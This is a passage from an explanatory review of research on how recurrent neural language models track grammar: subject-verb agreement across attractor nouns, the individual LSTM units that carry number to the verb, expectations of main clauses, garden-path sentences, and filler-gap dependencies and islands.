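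Marvin and Linzen also tested reflexive pronouns, which come after the verb but must still agree with the subject in number. In sentences like "The manager that the architects like doubted himself", the LSTM scored 55% and people 87%. Even without an intervening clause, the LSTM scored only 83%, partly because "herself" is a rarer word.

### Could the models be using a shortcut?

A model can score well on sentences with attractors without identifying the subject. Kuncoro and colleagues pointed out in their conference talk that the subject is the first noun in about 80% of the Wikipedia sentences with several attractors. A network could get most of these right by storing the number of the first noun and ignoring later nouns. When they tested the LSTM on sentences in which the first noun was no longer a reliable guide, they found that relying on the first noun had inflated its results.

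But results from Marvin and Linzen's LSTM suggest that the network was not following only that rule. Their LSTM scored 99% on sentences like "The bankers knew the officer smiles", where the first noun is not the subject of "smiles", and only 57% on sentences like "The farmer near the parents smiles", where it is. A pure first-noun rule would have produced 50% and 100%. The LSTM seems instead to have favored nearby nouns. The two sets of sentences are very different, though, and a network may well rely on the first noun in long encyclopedia sentences and on the nearest in short constructed ones.

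The network that Linzen and colleagues trained directly on number had already shown behaviour that neither rule explains. They gave it pairs such as "The toys of the boy" and "The toys that the boy". After "of", the coming verb must agree with "toys", and after "that" it must agree with "boy". The network was right in all 40 sentences with "of" and 37 of the 40 with "that", so changing one function word changed which noun determined its prediction. When they lengthened the phrase to "The houses that the man from the office across the street", it predicted correctly at "man" but went wrong as more words followed.

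Linzen and Leonard (2018), in *Distinct patterns of syntactic agreement errors in recurrent networks and humans*, traced this kind of failure to a different shortcut, the assumption that relative clauses are short. They used prefixes such as "The lion that the tigers" and "The lion that the extremely hungry tigers". In both, the next verb belongs to "tigers" and should be plural. The longer the clause, the more often the network chose a singular verb to match "lion", although it had just read "tigers". After the clause's verb, "ate", a longer clause instead made the network better at choosing a singular verb for "lion". The network seems to have treated the clause as finished after a certain number of words. This expectation is usually correct, but it depends more on the number of words than on whether the clause has had its verb.

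Building phrase structure into the network helps. Kuncoro and colleagues tested recurrent neural network grammars, which build a tree as they process a sentence and compress each finished phrase into a single vector. With four attractors, these made 8.9% errors on average, against 14.1% for the LSTM. An ordinary LSTM given the same tree symbols as extra words did not improve in this way, so the gain came from compressing phrases. The best version labelled each phrase before producing the words in it, and so predicted upcoming structure earliest. Versions that labelled phrases later made 9.7% and 9.9% errors.

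### Do people make the same mistakes?

People make agreement errors too, so an error does not show that a network lacks grammar. The pattern of errors is more informative. Linzen and Leonard had 384 people read openings such as "The demo tape from the popular rock singers" and choose between "is" and "are". They gave the same openings to their networks. Both the people and the networks made more errors when the noun nearest the verb differed in number from the subject, especially when the subject was singular and the nearest noun was plural.

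People and the networks differed on relative clauses. People made slightly fewer errors when the attractor was inside one, as in "The demo tape that promoted the rock singers", than when it followed a preposition. The networks made many more, with error rates of up to 30% with 50 units and 24% with 1,000. In sentences like "The bird that ate the worms near the trees", a second attractor raised the networks' error rate but not people's. The usual explanation for the human results is that the clause boundary shields the subject from nouns inside the clause, and the networks had no comparable protection.

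Linzen and Leonard trained their networks directly on number, so their results may not carry over in detail to language models. Models trained on word prediction also match people only partly, according to *Neural Language Models Capture Some, But Not All Agreement Attraction Effects*. In *Priorless Recurrent Networks Learn Curiously*, Mitchell and Bowers found that recurrent networks also learn agreement in sentence structures that occur in no human language and that people struggle to process. So near-human accuracy on Italian is poor evidence that an LSTM learned agreement the way people do.

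### When does the expectation form?

All of these tests measure the model's output. When a recurrent network reliably passes them on sentences with attractors, its state must have carried the subject's number as far as the verb, but the output does not show which units held it or how many did.

Comparing the probabilities of the two verb forms doesn't show when the expectation formed. The LSTM might encode that the verb should be singular as soon as it processes "boy", or only at "cars", and the probabilities at the verb would be the same. The results also don't show that a model predicts a particular verb, since in the nonsense sentences of Gulordava and colleagues, neither candidate was ever the most probable next word.

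In an early look inside their number-prediction network, Linzen and colleagues found a unit that followed the number of "toys" through "of the boy" but reset at "that" and switched to the number of "boy". They did not check whether the network depended on this unit. Ablation can test this, and *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) describes number units whose removal damages agreement only over long distances.

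## How does an LSTM hold a verb's number until the verb arrives?

The most detailed answer comes from one network, the English LSTM that Gulordava and colleagues trained on Wikipedia text. Lakretz and colleagues set its 1,300 units to zero one at a time and checked how often the network still gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one.

They built their test sentences from templates so they could set each noun's number separately. The simplest was "the boy greets the guy". Harder ones put adverbs before the verb ("the boy most probably greets the guy") or a phrase with another noun ("the boy near the car greets the guy"). Each combination of singular and plural had 600 sentences, drawn from a small vocabulary that included 20 nouns and 15 verbs.

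### The units that matter over long distances

Two units stood out because the network made many more errors without them, unit 776 when the subject was plural and unit 988 when it was singular. The table gives the percentage of correct choices for sentences with a second noun before the verb. A dash means that accuracy fell by less than 10 points.

| Opening of the sentence | Intact network | Without 776 | Without 988 |
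|---|---|---|---|
| The boys near the car | 92.0% | 48.0% | – |
| The boy near the cars | 87.2% | – | 54.2% |
| The boys near the cars | 99.0% | 78.3% | – |
| The boy near the car | 99.2% | – | – |

When the two nouns differed in number, removing the relevant unit (776 or 988) reduced the network's accuracy to near chance. No other unit had a comparable effect. Removing either unit did little harm when only one or two adverbs stood before the verb. On the Wikipedia sentences of Linzen and colleagues, removing unit 776 lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but removing unit 988 had no such effect.

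This lopsided pattern may reflect a default to the singular. Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, split every activation in the same LSTM into the part that came from a chosen word and the part that came from everything else, then measured how each part contributed to the scores of the verb forms. Plural verbs depended strongly on the subject, but singular verbs did not, apparently because fixed terms in the network's weights already favoured them. That would explain why removing the plural unit did damage even when both nouns were plural, while removing the singular unit did little when both were singular. Lakretz and colleagues had suggested the opposite default, since plural verb forms are more common in English text and the intact network did slightly worse on singular subjects with plural attractors. The ablation of unit 988 does not show which default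 is correct, because accuracy ended up near 50% rather than well above or below it.

Accuracy near chance is also consistent with how the units signal number. After a plural subject, unit 776 takes a large negative value and unit 988 stays closer to zero. After a singular subject, the pattern reverses. When 776 is fixed at zero after "The boys", neither unit carries a number signal, so the attractor can influence the choice of verb.

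Setting units to zero one at a time can miss units that work together, and zero may not be a unit's neutral value. In *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021) avoided both problems by searching for a small set of units and learning values for them that would make the network choose the other verb form. Overwriting about three units at every word reversed the choice in 99% of sentences. Every run of the search selected units 776, 79 and 498, and 44% of runs selected unit 988. The one-at-a-time ablations had missed units 79 and 498.

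When De Cao and colleagues overwrote units only at the subject, changing five units was enough to reverse 89% of choices, and those units never included 776 or 988. The search picked only first-layer units, which feed the second layer, where 776 and 988 are. They suggest that these first-layer units start a memory that other components then hold. The search also changed only hidden values, so altering 776 for one word would have left its memory cell untouched. Agreement in this network therefore involves more than two units, even if only two carry the number past an attractor.

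### From the subject to the verb

Lakretz and colleagues plotted the gates and memory cells of both number units, averaged over many sentences. In "The boy near the cars greets", unit 988 works as follows.

At "boy", the unit clears its cell and stores a new, negative value. If the subject were "boys", its input gate would stay shut. Through "near the cars", the forget gate stays close to 1 and the input gate close to 0, so the attractor "cars" doesn't change the stored value. The output gate then opens for the verb. Unit 776 does the same for plural subjects.

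Lakretz and colleagues describe this sequence as an ideal solution and report that both units follow it, except that the input gate is still slightly open at the word right after the subject. They speculate that this helps with compound nouns such as "the boy scouts", where the second noun determines the number and a unit that had already shut its input gate would miss it.

The forget gate has to stay very close to 1 for this to work. If a unit receives no new input and its forget gate stays at 0.98, it keeps 0.98⁵, or about 90%, of its value after five words. With the gate at 0.70, it keeps only about 17%. The unit with the lower gate value would still be useful in "the boy probably greets", where one word intervenes and 70% of the value remains.

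A high forget gate alone isn't enough. Suppose the first unit stores a value of 1 at "boy", and at "cars" its input gate is half open to a candidate of −1. Its value would fall from 0.96 to about 0.44 in a single step. If the input gate were fully open, the value would fall to nearly zero.

A unit's stored value affects the prediction through the unit's output weights, one for each word in the vocabulary. Lakretz and colleagues found that the weights of units 776 and 988 to singular verb forms were clearly separate from their weights to plural forms. The signs of the weights also fit the stored values. Unit 988 holds a negative value for a singular subject and has negative weights to singular verbs, so their product is positive and raises those verbs' scores. Two other units, picked arbitrarily for comparison, showed no such separation.

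For example, suppose the cell of unit 988 holds −1.2 and the output gate is fully open. The hidden value is then tanh(−1.2), or about −0.83. With a weight of −0.5 to "greets" and 0.5 to "greet", the unit adds 0.42 to the score of "greets" and subtracts 0.42 from the score of "greet". The softmax function exponentiates the scores to turn them into probabilities, so these changes multiply the odds of "greets" over "greet" by about 2.3. The effect on "sees" over "see" is about the same if the weights are similar.

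### Units that follow the latest noun

The network still handled short distances when either number unit was missing, so it must also have been getting the number from elsewhere. Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear classifier to read the subject's number from the network's activity at the subject, excluding the number units, 776 and 988, and then applied it at later words. It worked fairly well up to the second "the" in "The boy near the cars". At "cars" it became reliably wrong, because that activity now signalled the number of "cars". A classifier that read only the memory cell of 776 or 988 stayed accurate throughout.

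They found ten short-range units in the second layer that behave this way. Each encodes the number of the most recent noun, and its output weights separate singular from plural verbs, as those of the long-range units do. Removing all ten reduced accuracy on the easy templates more than removing ten random units did.

The network therefore has two ways of predicting a verb's number, and they conflict whenever there is an attractor. After "The boy near the cars", unit 988 favours "greets" while the short-range units favour "greet". Lakretz and colleagues noticed that the long-range units were almost always right even when the network predicted the wrong form, and they suspect that the short-range units had outweighed the long-range ones. They did not test this, but it would fit the behavioural results, in which the same kind of network was usually right across an attractor but made more errors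 there than elsewhere.

### What keeps the gates shut

A number unit can stay unaffected by "cars" only if something distinguishes "cars" from "boy", since both are nouns. Lakretz and colleagues looked for units that track how far the sentence structure is from being complete. They measured this by the number of open syntactic nodes, roughly the number of phrases that have begun but not yet ended. In "Ten really ecstatic cousins of four teachers are quickly laughing", the count climbs to 6 at "teachers" and drops to 2 at "are", where the subject phrase is over.

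The count tends to rise with a word's position in the sentence, so a regression could predict it from position alone, without any information about structure. They therefore sampled words so that position and count were unrelated. A linear regression on the hidden state still accounted for 85% of the variation in the count (R² = 0.85). A few units had unusually large weights in the regression. Removing these "syntax units" together harmed agreement across attractors more than removing random groups of the same size, although the difference was borderline for plural subjects with a singular attractor (p = 0.052).

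One of them, unit 1150, has an easily readable pattern. Its cell value rises from the subject onwards and drops sharply after that subject's verb. It stays high through a relative clause that contains another verb, and even through a stretch with two extra nouns and two extra verbs.

Unit 1150 also has exceptionally strong connections to the gates of both number units. The weights to their forget gates are large and positive, and those to their input gates are large and negative. All four lie between 7 and 16 standard deviations from the average incoming weight. A gate's value is a weighted sum of its inputs, squashed to lie between 0 and 1 by the function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). For an illustration, let the weights be 4 and −4, let the hidden value of 1150 be 0.9, and ignore all other inputs:

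forget gate = σ(4 · 0.9) ≈ 0.97

input gate = σ(−4 · 0.9) ≈ 0.03

With these settings, a number unit keeps its value when new nouns appear. When the dependency ends and unit 1150 switches to −0.9, the two results swap, and the number unit replaces its old value with a new one. The same connection therefore controls both keeping and updating the value. Each number unit, when active, also pushes the other's forget and input gates towards zero, so the two are unlikely to signal singular and plural at once.

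The evidence for this control is less direct than the evidence for the number units themselves. It consists of the weights and the timing of unit 1150's activity. Removing unit 776 or 988 alone reduced agreement to chance, but removing 1150 alone did not, so other units must help to set the gates.

Chien, Zhang and Honey (2020), in *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models*, identified unit 1150 without testing agreement. They ran the network on the second halves of long sentences from *Anna Karenina*, preceded by either the true first half or a random one, and measured how quickly each unit's activity stopped depending on which first half the network had read. The difference in activity halved in less than 3 words for about 70% of the units in the second layer, but took about 7 words to halve for unit 1150. This unit also had more strong connections to other units' gates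 than any other unit did. Chien and colleagues did not find the same link between long memory and many connections in a smaller LSTM or in a gated recurrent unit network, which has a simpler design than an LSTM, so some recurrent networks may lack such a hub.

The number units carry information over long distances, yet their timescales were only about 3 words. This may be because Chien and colleagues joined the halves at a comma followed by "and", where a new clause often brings a new subject and the old number is no longer needed. A unit whose gates respond to sentence structure has no fixed rate of forgetting. It can keep 0.98 of its value at each word while a verb is pending, then lose it in one step afterwards.

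### Where the errors begin

Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) had already studied the same English network in *Under the Hood*, using probes instead of ablations. They trained the probes to predict the verb's number from the hidden state, the memory cells and the three gates in each layer. The second layer's memory cells gave the best results. Averaged over the words of a sentence, the probe was right 91% of the time when the LSTM went on to choose the correct verb form, and 65% of the time when it did not.

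These probes worked well near the subject and the verb but less well in between, although the network must have retained the number throughout. Giulianelli and colleagues suspected that the network stored it in a different form there. They took sentences with five words between subject and verb, the third of them an attractor, and trained a separate probe at each position. They then tested every probe at every position, since a probe trained at one position would also work at the others if the form never changed.

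The probe trained at the subject did poorly on later words. Probes trained on the words between the subject and the verb did well at one another's positions, even after the attractor. So the network seems to encode number differently at the subject than it does between the subject and the verb. The short-range units probably explain this. At the subject they all encode its number, so a probe trained there will rely on them and make errors when they switch to the number of the next noun.

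In sentences that the LSTM got wrong, the probes fell below chance after the attractor. More surprisingly, they were already less accurate at the subject and the word after it, before any attractor had appeared. This suggests that part of the problem was poor encoding of the subject's number. Lakretz and colleagues, however, found that the long-range units were nearly always right. The difference may be due to the choice of sentences, since Lakretz and colleagues used 20 familiar nouns, while the Wikipedia sentences contain many whose number the network might recognise less easily.

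Giulianelli and colleagues then used the probes to change the network's state. They paused the LSTM at the subject of a sentence and had a probe predict the verb's number from the hidden state and memory cells. They changed those activations slightly to bring the probe's answer closer to the correct one, then let the LSTM continue. On the English test sentences of Gulordava and colleagues, the LSTM's accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4%, and on the nonsense versions from 70.7% to 75.6%.

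One of the sentences began "An official estimate issued in 2003". Before the correction, the LSTM gave "suggest" a log probability of −5.70 and "suggests" −5.75, so the wrong form was slightly more likely. After the correction, it gave "suggest" −6.44 and "suggests" −5.69. The scores of the words in between hardly changed.

The correction served as a causal test, showing that the network uses the direction the probe found in its activations and that a change at the subject lasts until the verb several words later. It does not by itself make the LSTM a better model, because it used the right answer. The correction removed about a third of the errors on real sentences and a sixth on nonsense ones. The remaining errors may have arisen later, or the correction may have been too small to fix them.

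### Two subjects waiting for their verbs

If only one or two units can carry number past an attractor, the network should lack the capacity to track two such dependencies at once. In "The boy that the farmer near the fathers watches knows the daughters", the number of "boy" must last until "knows", and the number of "farmer" must last past "fathers" until "watches". A unit already holding the number of "boy" cannot also store the number of "farmer". Lakretz and colleagues tested this in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*. They predicted that the network would fail on the inner verb, "watches", even though it is closer to its subject than the outer verb is to its own.

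The team switched to Italian because Gulordava and colleagues' Italian model handles nested clauses better than the English one. They first confirmed that it had number units, though arranged differently. Its most important unit, 815, signals both numbers, with a negative value for singular and a positive one for plural. Removing it lowered accuracy for plural subjects with a singular attractor from 94% to 75%, still well above chance. The team then trained 19 more Italian models from different random starting points. Removing a single unit did not reduce any of the 20 models to chance, but removing the two most important units reduced average accuracy for plural subjects to chance. Removing more pushed the models towards choosing the singular nearly every time. In 19 of the 20, the top unit's gates behaved much as they did in the English model. The models also had a few units that carried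 grammatical gender from a noun to a later adjective.

The nested sentences confirmed the prediction. When "boy" and "farmer" differed in number, the Italian model did worse than chance on the inner verb, usually giving "watches" the number of "boy". It did much better on the outer verb. In shorter sentences such as "The son that the boy observes avoids", where the inner verb directly follows its subject, the model made many errors on the inner verb but stayed above chance, presumably because the short-range units could supply the number.

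The difficulty came from nesting rather than from having two subjects. The model made almost no errors on "The son says that the friend next to the boy knows", where the first dependency is complete before the second begins. Unit 815 returned to about zero after "says" and then encoded the number of "friend".

The team also gave these sentences to 61 Italian-speaking students, who read them one word at a time and pressed a key when they noticed a violation. Missing a wrong verb form counted as an error. Like the model, the students made more errors on the inner verb than on the outer one when the two subjects differed in number. But lengthening the inner dependency did not significantly increase their errors, as it had the model's, and they stayed just above chance on the hardest inner verbs (p = 0.028). The paper suggests that the difference could be one of degree, with people able to manage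 two long dependencies but not three. The comparison is loose, since the model was predicting a verb and the students were judging one they had already seen.

The limit probably reflects the training text as much as the LSTM's design. In *Can RNNs learn Recursive Nested Subject-Verb Agreements?*, Lakretz, Crabbé and colleagues (2021) trained small LSTMs on an artificial language full of nested clauses. In one network, a single unit carried the grammatical numbers of three nouns at once. The latest noun's number made a large difference to the unit's value, and earlier nouns' numbers made small differences. But with 12 words between each noun or verb and the next, the unit lost the first noun's number, and none of the networks learned to handle sentences nested more deeply than those in training. Nested constructions are also hard for transformers, as *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance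 on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (2021) reports.

### Is this only memory?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still object that unit 988 only records that the subject was singular, and that calling its value an expectation about the verb adds nothing. The objection is strongest for the words between "boy" and "greets", when the value is in the memory cell but does not directly affect the network's next prediction if the output gate is closed.

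The output weights of unit 988 suggest that it does more than record the subject's number. They connect the unit directly to verb forms and separate singular forms from plural ones, which a record of the subject would not require. Once the output gate opens, the stored value therefore directly favors singular verbs. Lakretz and colleagues checked these weights only for the verbs in their sentences, so the unit may influence other words too.

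Timing is further evidence that the network does more than record past subjects, since a plain record would not be expected to change in step with the verbs. The number units' output gates open when the network has to predict the verb. Jumelet and colleagues point out that the verb's form depends only on the subject, but when that information is needed depends on the words in between. The artificial language provides a clearer example. Just before each verb, the hidden value of the unit that carried three numbers showed whether that verb's own subject was singular or plural, although the unit had received the three nouns in the opposite order.

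The output gate can at most respond to how likely a verb is at each point, so its timing should not be taken as foreknowledge. After "The boy", the next word could well have been "greets", and nothing in the input so far determines that "near" will come instead.

The Italian unit's return to zero after "says" is also evidence on this question, because the son is still singular at that point. The unit dropped the number once it was no longer needed for the verb. This evidence is stronger than the similar pattern in Elman's network, because removing unit 815 also damages agreement.

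So the number units carry an expectation in the sense used here, and their stored value is a form of lookahead while the verb is still several words away. It isn't a plan, because the units favour a number rather than a particular verb, and no experiment described here shows that they influence the words before the verb.

It is less certain how widely this account applies. The detailed circuit, including the syntax unit, comes from one English LSTM tested on short sentences with a vocabulary of a few dozen words. Lakretz and colleagues report that their main findings held in retrained versions, and De Cao and colleagues obtained similar results with five more, but all these models had essentially the same design and training text. Italian is the only other language studied here, and the team did not look for syntax units in the Italian model. The templates also leave out sentences with "will",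 which would have shown whether the number units reset once the verb's form no longer depends on the subject.

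## Do recurrent models know that a clause is still to come?

The agreement experiments test whether a model anticipates the form of a single verb. After "As the doctor studied the textbook", an entire main clause has to follow, and nearly any subject and verb would do. This leaves no pair like "greets" and "greet" to compare, so Futrell and colleagues compared the surprisal of whole endings.

### Two effects of one opening word

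Their test sentences come in sets of four, with and without "as" and with and without a second clause. The surprisals in this table are invented to show the calculation.

| Sentence | Surprisal of everything after "textbook" |
|---|---|
| As the doctor studied the textbook, the nurse walked into the office. | 40 bits |
| The doctor studied the textbook, the nurse walked into the office. | 46 bits |
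| As the doctor studied the textbook. | 7 bits |
| The doctor studied the textbook. | 3 bits |

The second sentence is awkward, because only a comma joins its two main clauses, and the third is incomplete.

Futrell and colleagues call the difference between the first two rows the matrix licensing effect, because "matrix clause" is another term for a main clause. Here it is 40 − 46 = −6 bits, so "as" made the same clause 2⁶, or 64, times as probable. The no-matrix penalty is the difference between the last two rows, 7 − 3 = 4 bits. This imaginary model gives stopping a probability of 1 in 8 without "as" and 1 in 128 with it. Subtracting the licensing effect from the penalty gives a combined interaction score of 4 − (−6) = 10 bits.

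Each subtraction compares identical endings after different openings. Comparing the first row directly with the third would be useless, because six more words are nearly always more surprising than a full stop.

The penalty is better evidence than the licensing effect that a model treats the main clause as required. A model could learn that a comma and a new clause often follow an "as" clause, yet give a full stop the same probability as it would without "as". The main clause would then gain probability from other continuations, such as "in the library". Part of the licensing effect may also come from the awkwardness of the second sentence. But if "as" makes a full stop less likely, the model's state must reflect in some way that the sentence is unfinished. This is a matter of degree, since a probability of 1 in 128 makes stopping unlikely but still possible.

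### Which models penalised stopping

Futrell and colleagues built 23 such sets and tested four models. Two were the large LSTMs from the agreement studies, Google's model and the one Gulordava and colleagues trained on English Wikipedia. The other two were trained on the Penn Treebank, a small collection of news text in which linguists have marked the phrase structure of every sentence. One was a recurrent neural network grammar trained on both the words and the marked structure, and the other was an LSTM trained only on the words.

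| Model | Training text | Main clause likelier after "as"? | Stopping less likely after "as"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google LSTM | about 800 million tokens | Yes | No (p = 0.9) |
| Wikipedia LSTM | about 90 million | Yes | Yes (p < 0.001) |
| Neural network grammar | about 1 million, with structure | Yes | Yes (p < 0.001) |
| Small LSTM | the same 1 million, words only | Yes, but least | No (p = 0.5) |

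The last two rows suggest that explicit structure can make up for a shortage of text. Futrell and colleagues conclude that a model needs either explicit structure or a large amount of data to represent the requirement fully. But a large amount of data isn't always enough, since the Google LSTM showed no penalty despite having about nine times as much text as the Wikipedia LSTM.

An earlier version of this work, *RNNs as psycholinguistic subjects* (Futrell, Wilcox and colleagues, 2018), described a penalty in both large LSTMs, including the Google model, but reported a significance test only for the combined score. The licensing effect alone can make that score high. In the 2019 results, the Google model's combined scores were between about 7 and 9 bits, although its penalty was indistinguishable from zero.

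### A network with a stack of open phrases

The neural network grammar has an obvious advantage on this test because its design includes a record of unfinished phrases. In *Recurrent Neural Network Grammars*, Dyer, Kuncoro and colleagues (2016) gave it a stack, a list whose newest item is removed first. At each step, the network opens a phrase of some type, produces a word, or closes the most recently opened phrase.

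To produce "The hungry cat meows.", the network opens a sentence, opens a noun phrase, produces "The", "hungry" and "cat", and closes the noun phrase. It then opens a verb phrase, produces "meows" and closes the verb phrase. Finally, it produces the full stop and closes the sentence. Whenever it closes a phrase, it takes the phrase's contents off the stack, combines them into one vector with a bidirectional LSTM, and puts that vector back on the stack. It chooses each step based on the stack, the words so far and its previous steps.

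Once the subordinate clause "As the doctor studied the textbook" has closed, the stack contains an open sentence with one finished clause inside it. An ordinary LSTM does not mark open phrases, so Lakretz and colleagues had to use a regression on the hidden state to estimate how many there were.

However, the stack does not force a main clause to follow. Dyer and colleagues' rules allow the network to produce a full stop at this point and close the sentence, so it must have learned from the training sentences that a sentence is unlikely to end here.

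The design also improved prediction in general. On the Penn Treebank, the grammar had a perplexity of 102.4, compared with 113.4 for an LSTM (lower is better). Dyer and colleagues later found a bug that had dropped the last item of every phrase, so that the vector for "the hungry cat" contained nothing about "cat". Fixing it raised the perplexity slightly to 105.2, still better than the LSTM's, and made the network considerably better at working out the structure of sentences.

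### How the expectation weakens

Futrell and colleagues tested how long the expectation lasts by lengthening the subordinate clause. They modified "the doctor" with a phrase, such as "in a white lab coat", or with a relative clause, such as "who was wearing a white lab coat" or the harder "who the administrator had recently hired". They modified "the textbook" similarly.

In the Wikipedia LSTM, the combined score fell steadily from roughly 10 bits to roughly 6 as the modifiers became longer and more complex, so the expectation was weaker but still substantial. The neural network grammar generally preserved the expectation best, with one unexplained exception, when a relative clause like "that described several recent advances in cancer therapy" followed "the textbook". The small LSTM's score was about 1 bit or less throughout. The Google model showed no clear pattern, and in the 2018 version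 of the experiment, modifiers on "the textbook" had strengthened its expectation.

These scores all come from endings that the researchers supplied, but in the 2018 paper Futrell and colleagues also had the two large LSTMs generate endings. An opening like "The author who the editor" needs two more verb phrases, one for the editor and one for the author. "The manuscript that the author who the editor" needs three. The researchers drew nine completions from each model for each of 20 openings of both kinds, and checked by hand whether the right number of verb phrases followed and agreed with their subjects.

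Both models usually supplied two verb phrases when two were needed, and the Google model did so more often. Neither could reliably supply three, although the Wikipedia model's accuracy fell less. People have similar trouble. According to unpublished data cited in the paper, they complete the easier openings correctly nearly every time and the harder ones 40 to 60% of the time. The networks did worse than people on both.

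### Expectations that prove wrong

A model can also predict the main clause in the wrong place. In "When the dog scratched the vet with his new assistant took off the muzzle", most readers first think the dog scratched the vet. They discover at "took off" that the vet is the subject of the main clause, which had already begun. Psycholinguists call this a garden path, and a comma after "scratched" prevents it.

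In 32 sets of sentences, Futrell and colleagues subtracted the surprisal of "took off" with the comma from its surprisal without the comma. Surprisal was higher without the comma in all four models, though only slightly in the small LSTM. The six words just before "took off" are the same in both versions, so the comma's effect on the model's state must have lasted through all six. This adds to what the "as" sentences show, because a model that registered only that a main clause was due somewhere should not assign "took off" a higher surprisal in one version. These models' predictions also depended on whether the clause was likely to have started.

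The Google LSTM showed no penalty for stopping in the earlier test, but it showed a clear garden-path effect here. Its earlier failure therefore doesn't mean that it was completely insensitive to clause structure.

The verb is a subtler clue. "Struggled" can't take an object, so in "When the dog struggled the vet with his new assistant took off the muzzle", the vet has to belong to a new clause even without a comma. A model that had learned this should give "took off" a higher probability here than after a verb that can take an object. Both large LSTMs did. The neural network grammar and the small LSTM showed no significant difference between the two kinds of verb, probably because a million words of training text contain too few examples of most verbs to learn which take objects. Having the structure marked in the training text did not make up for the shortage of examples.

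A second kind of garden path depends on an ambiguous verb form. "The woman brought the sandwich from the kitchen tripped on the carpet" is grammatical if someone brought the sandwich to her, but "brought" looks like the main verb until "tripped" arrives. Adding "who was" before "brought" removes the ambiguity. Leaving those words out raised the surprisal of "tripped" by 3.6 bits in the Wikipedia LSTM, 2.8 in the neural network grammar, 1.9 in the Google LSTM and 0.3 in the small LSTM.

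Replacing "brought" with "given" should remove the effect, since "given" cannot be a main verb. The change reduced the effect in every model except the small LSTM, but the effect remained significant in the other three. These models seem to have learned that "given" makes a relative clause more likely, but not that it cannot be a main verb. The 2018 paper found that meaning can also matter. A witness can examine something and evidence cannot, so "The witness examined by the lawyer" is easier to misread at first than "The evidence examined by the lawyer". The Wikipedia LSTM assigned slightly higher surprisal to "by the lawyer" after "witness" than after "evidence", but the difference was not significant in the Google model.

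Garden-path effects in people usually get stronger the longer they have followed the wrong reading. In the Wikipedia LSTM and the small LSTM, the effects got weaker as the ambiguous stretch got longer, much as the Wikipedia LSTM's expectation of a main clause had weakened after long modifiers. Wrong expectations apparently fade in these networks, as correct ones do.

### Waiting for something to be missing

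Some words create an expectation that a later position will be empty. In "I know what the lion devoured at sunrise", "devoured" has no object after it because "what" already fills that role. Linguists call "what" the filler and the empty position the gap. If "that" replaces "what", "devoured" needs an object.

Wilcox, Levy and colleagues (2018), in *What do RNN Language Models Learn about Filler-Gap Dependencies?*, tested the two large LSTMs with a design much like the one for main clauses:

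- I know that the lion devoured a gazelle at sunrise.
- I know what the lion devoured a gazelle at sunrise.
- I know that the lion devoured at sunrise.
- I know what the lion devoured at sunrise.

If "what" creates an expectation of a gap, the second sentence should be more surprising than the first. If a gap needs a filler, the third should be more surprising than the fourth. Adding the two differences gives a single score, called the wh-licensing interaction. For simple sentences like these it is typically about 4 bits, according to a follow-up, Wilcox, Levy and Futrell (2019), in *What Syntactic Structures block Dependencies in RNN Language Models?*

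Both LSTMs had clearly positive scores whether the gap was the subject, the object or the indirect object. A model that predicted each word from only the previous four scored exactly zero. Adding up to 12 words between the filler and the gap made little consistent difference. The score at the second gap fell sharply in "I know what devoured at sunrise", where the subject is missing too. The LSTMs had learned that one filler usually goes with one gap, so the first gap largely removed the expectation of a second.

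*Structural Supervision Improves Learning of Non-Local Grammatical Dependencies* (Wilcox, Qian and colleagues, 2019) compared a neural network grammar with an LSTM trained on the same million words. The grammar's stack helped it keep a high score when a long modifier came before the gap, while the LSTM's score was lower to begin with and fell. But the grammar no longer showed a significant effect when the gap was inside a further clause, as in "I know who the chauffeur said your aunt insulted at the party".

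### Where a gap is not allowed

Linguists use the term "island" for a structure that can't contain a gap belonging to a filler outside it. A clause that begins with "whether" is an island. "I know what Alex said your friend devoured at the party" is fine, but "I know what Alex said whether your friend devoured at the party" is not. If a model has learned this, "what" should affect the probability of a gap less inside the "whether" clause than inside the clause without it.

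Wilcox and colleagues counted an island as learned if the licensing score was significantly lower inside it, even if it did not reach zero. By this standard, both LSTMs had learned that a gap can't be inside a clause like "after the librarian placed on the wrong shelf". They also mostly met the standard for relative clauses, where seven of eight comparisons showed a significant drop. The Google model met it for clauses that begin with "whether", while the Wikipedia model's result fell just short of significance in the comparison with clauses that begin with "that". Neither model had learned that a phrase attached to a subject is an island, as in "I know who the painting by fetched a high price".

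Complicated syntax might explain the lower scores inside islands. Shammur Chowdhury and Roberto Zamparelli argued in 2018 that recurrent networks were merely responding to this complexity. An LSTM might lose information in a complicated clause, including the filler. In their follow-up, Wilcox and colleagues tested this with a different expectation, about the gender of a pronoun. After "The actress said whether they insulted", both models still favoured "her" over "his" as strongly as they did without "whether". The same was true of five other islands. The LSTMs could therefore carry information into an island, and the weakening was specific to the expectation of a gap. With three more islands tested, the Google model had learned five of seven and the Wikipedia model six of seven.

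An island should suspend the expectation of a gap only until the island ends. In "I know who, after insulting the hostess, the count talked with on the balcony", the gap after "with" is allowed because it comes after the island, "after insulting the hostess". Wilcox, Levy and Futrell (2019), in *Hierarchical Representation in Neural Language Models*, found that the models' expectation partly returned after an island. In the Google model, removing the filler made a gap only about 1 bit more surprising inside an island, but 2 to 5 bits more surprising after one. The expectation returned less reliably in the Wikipedia model, and in both models it was weaker than in sentences with no island.

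The same paper also tested clauses inside clauses. After "The diamond that the thief", both LSTMs rated "stole" and "glittered" about equally likely, although only "stole" makes sense for a thief. But after "The diamond that the thief stole", they strongly favoured "glittered". So they had kept information about the diamond through the inner clause and used it to predict the diamond's verb.

Later work has made the island results look less secure. In *Generalizations across filler-gap dependencies in neural language models*, Howitt, Nair and colleagues (2024) retested the Wikipedia LSTM. They confirmed that it links "what" to a gap in simple sentences, but it failed the strictest test of islands, because the filler's influence did not fall to zero inside an island in any construction. The model also assigned higher surprisal to "the cheese" in grammatical sentences such as "It is apparent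 that Mary bought the bag that held the cheese" than in the ungrammatical versions with "these snacks" in place of "apparent", yet the combined score indicated that it had learned the island. Wilcox and colleagues had already stopped combining the two halves of the score in their 2019 paper on recovery, for a similar reason.

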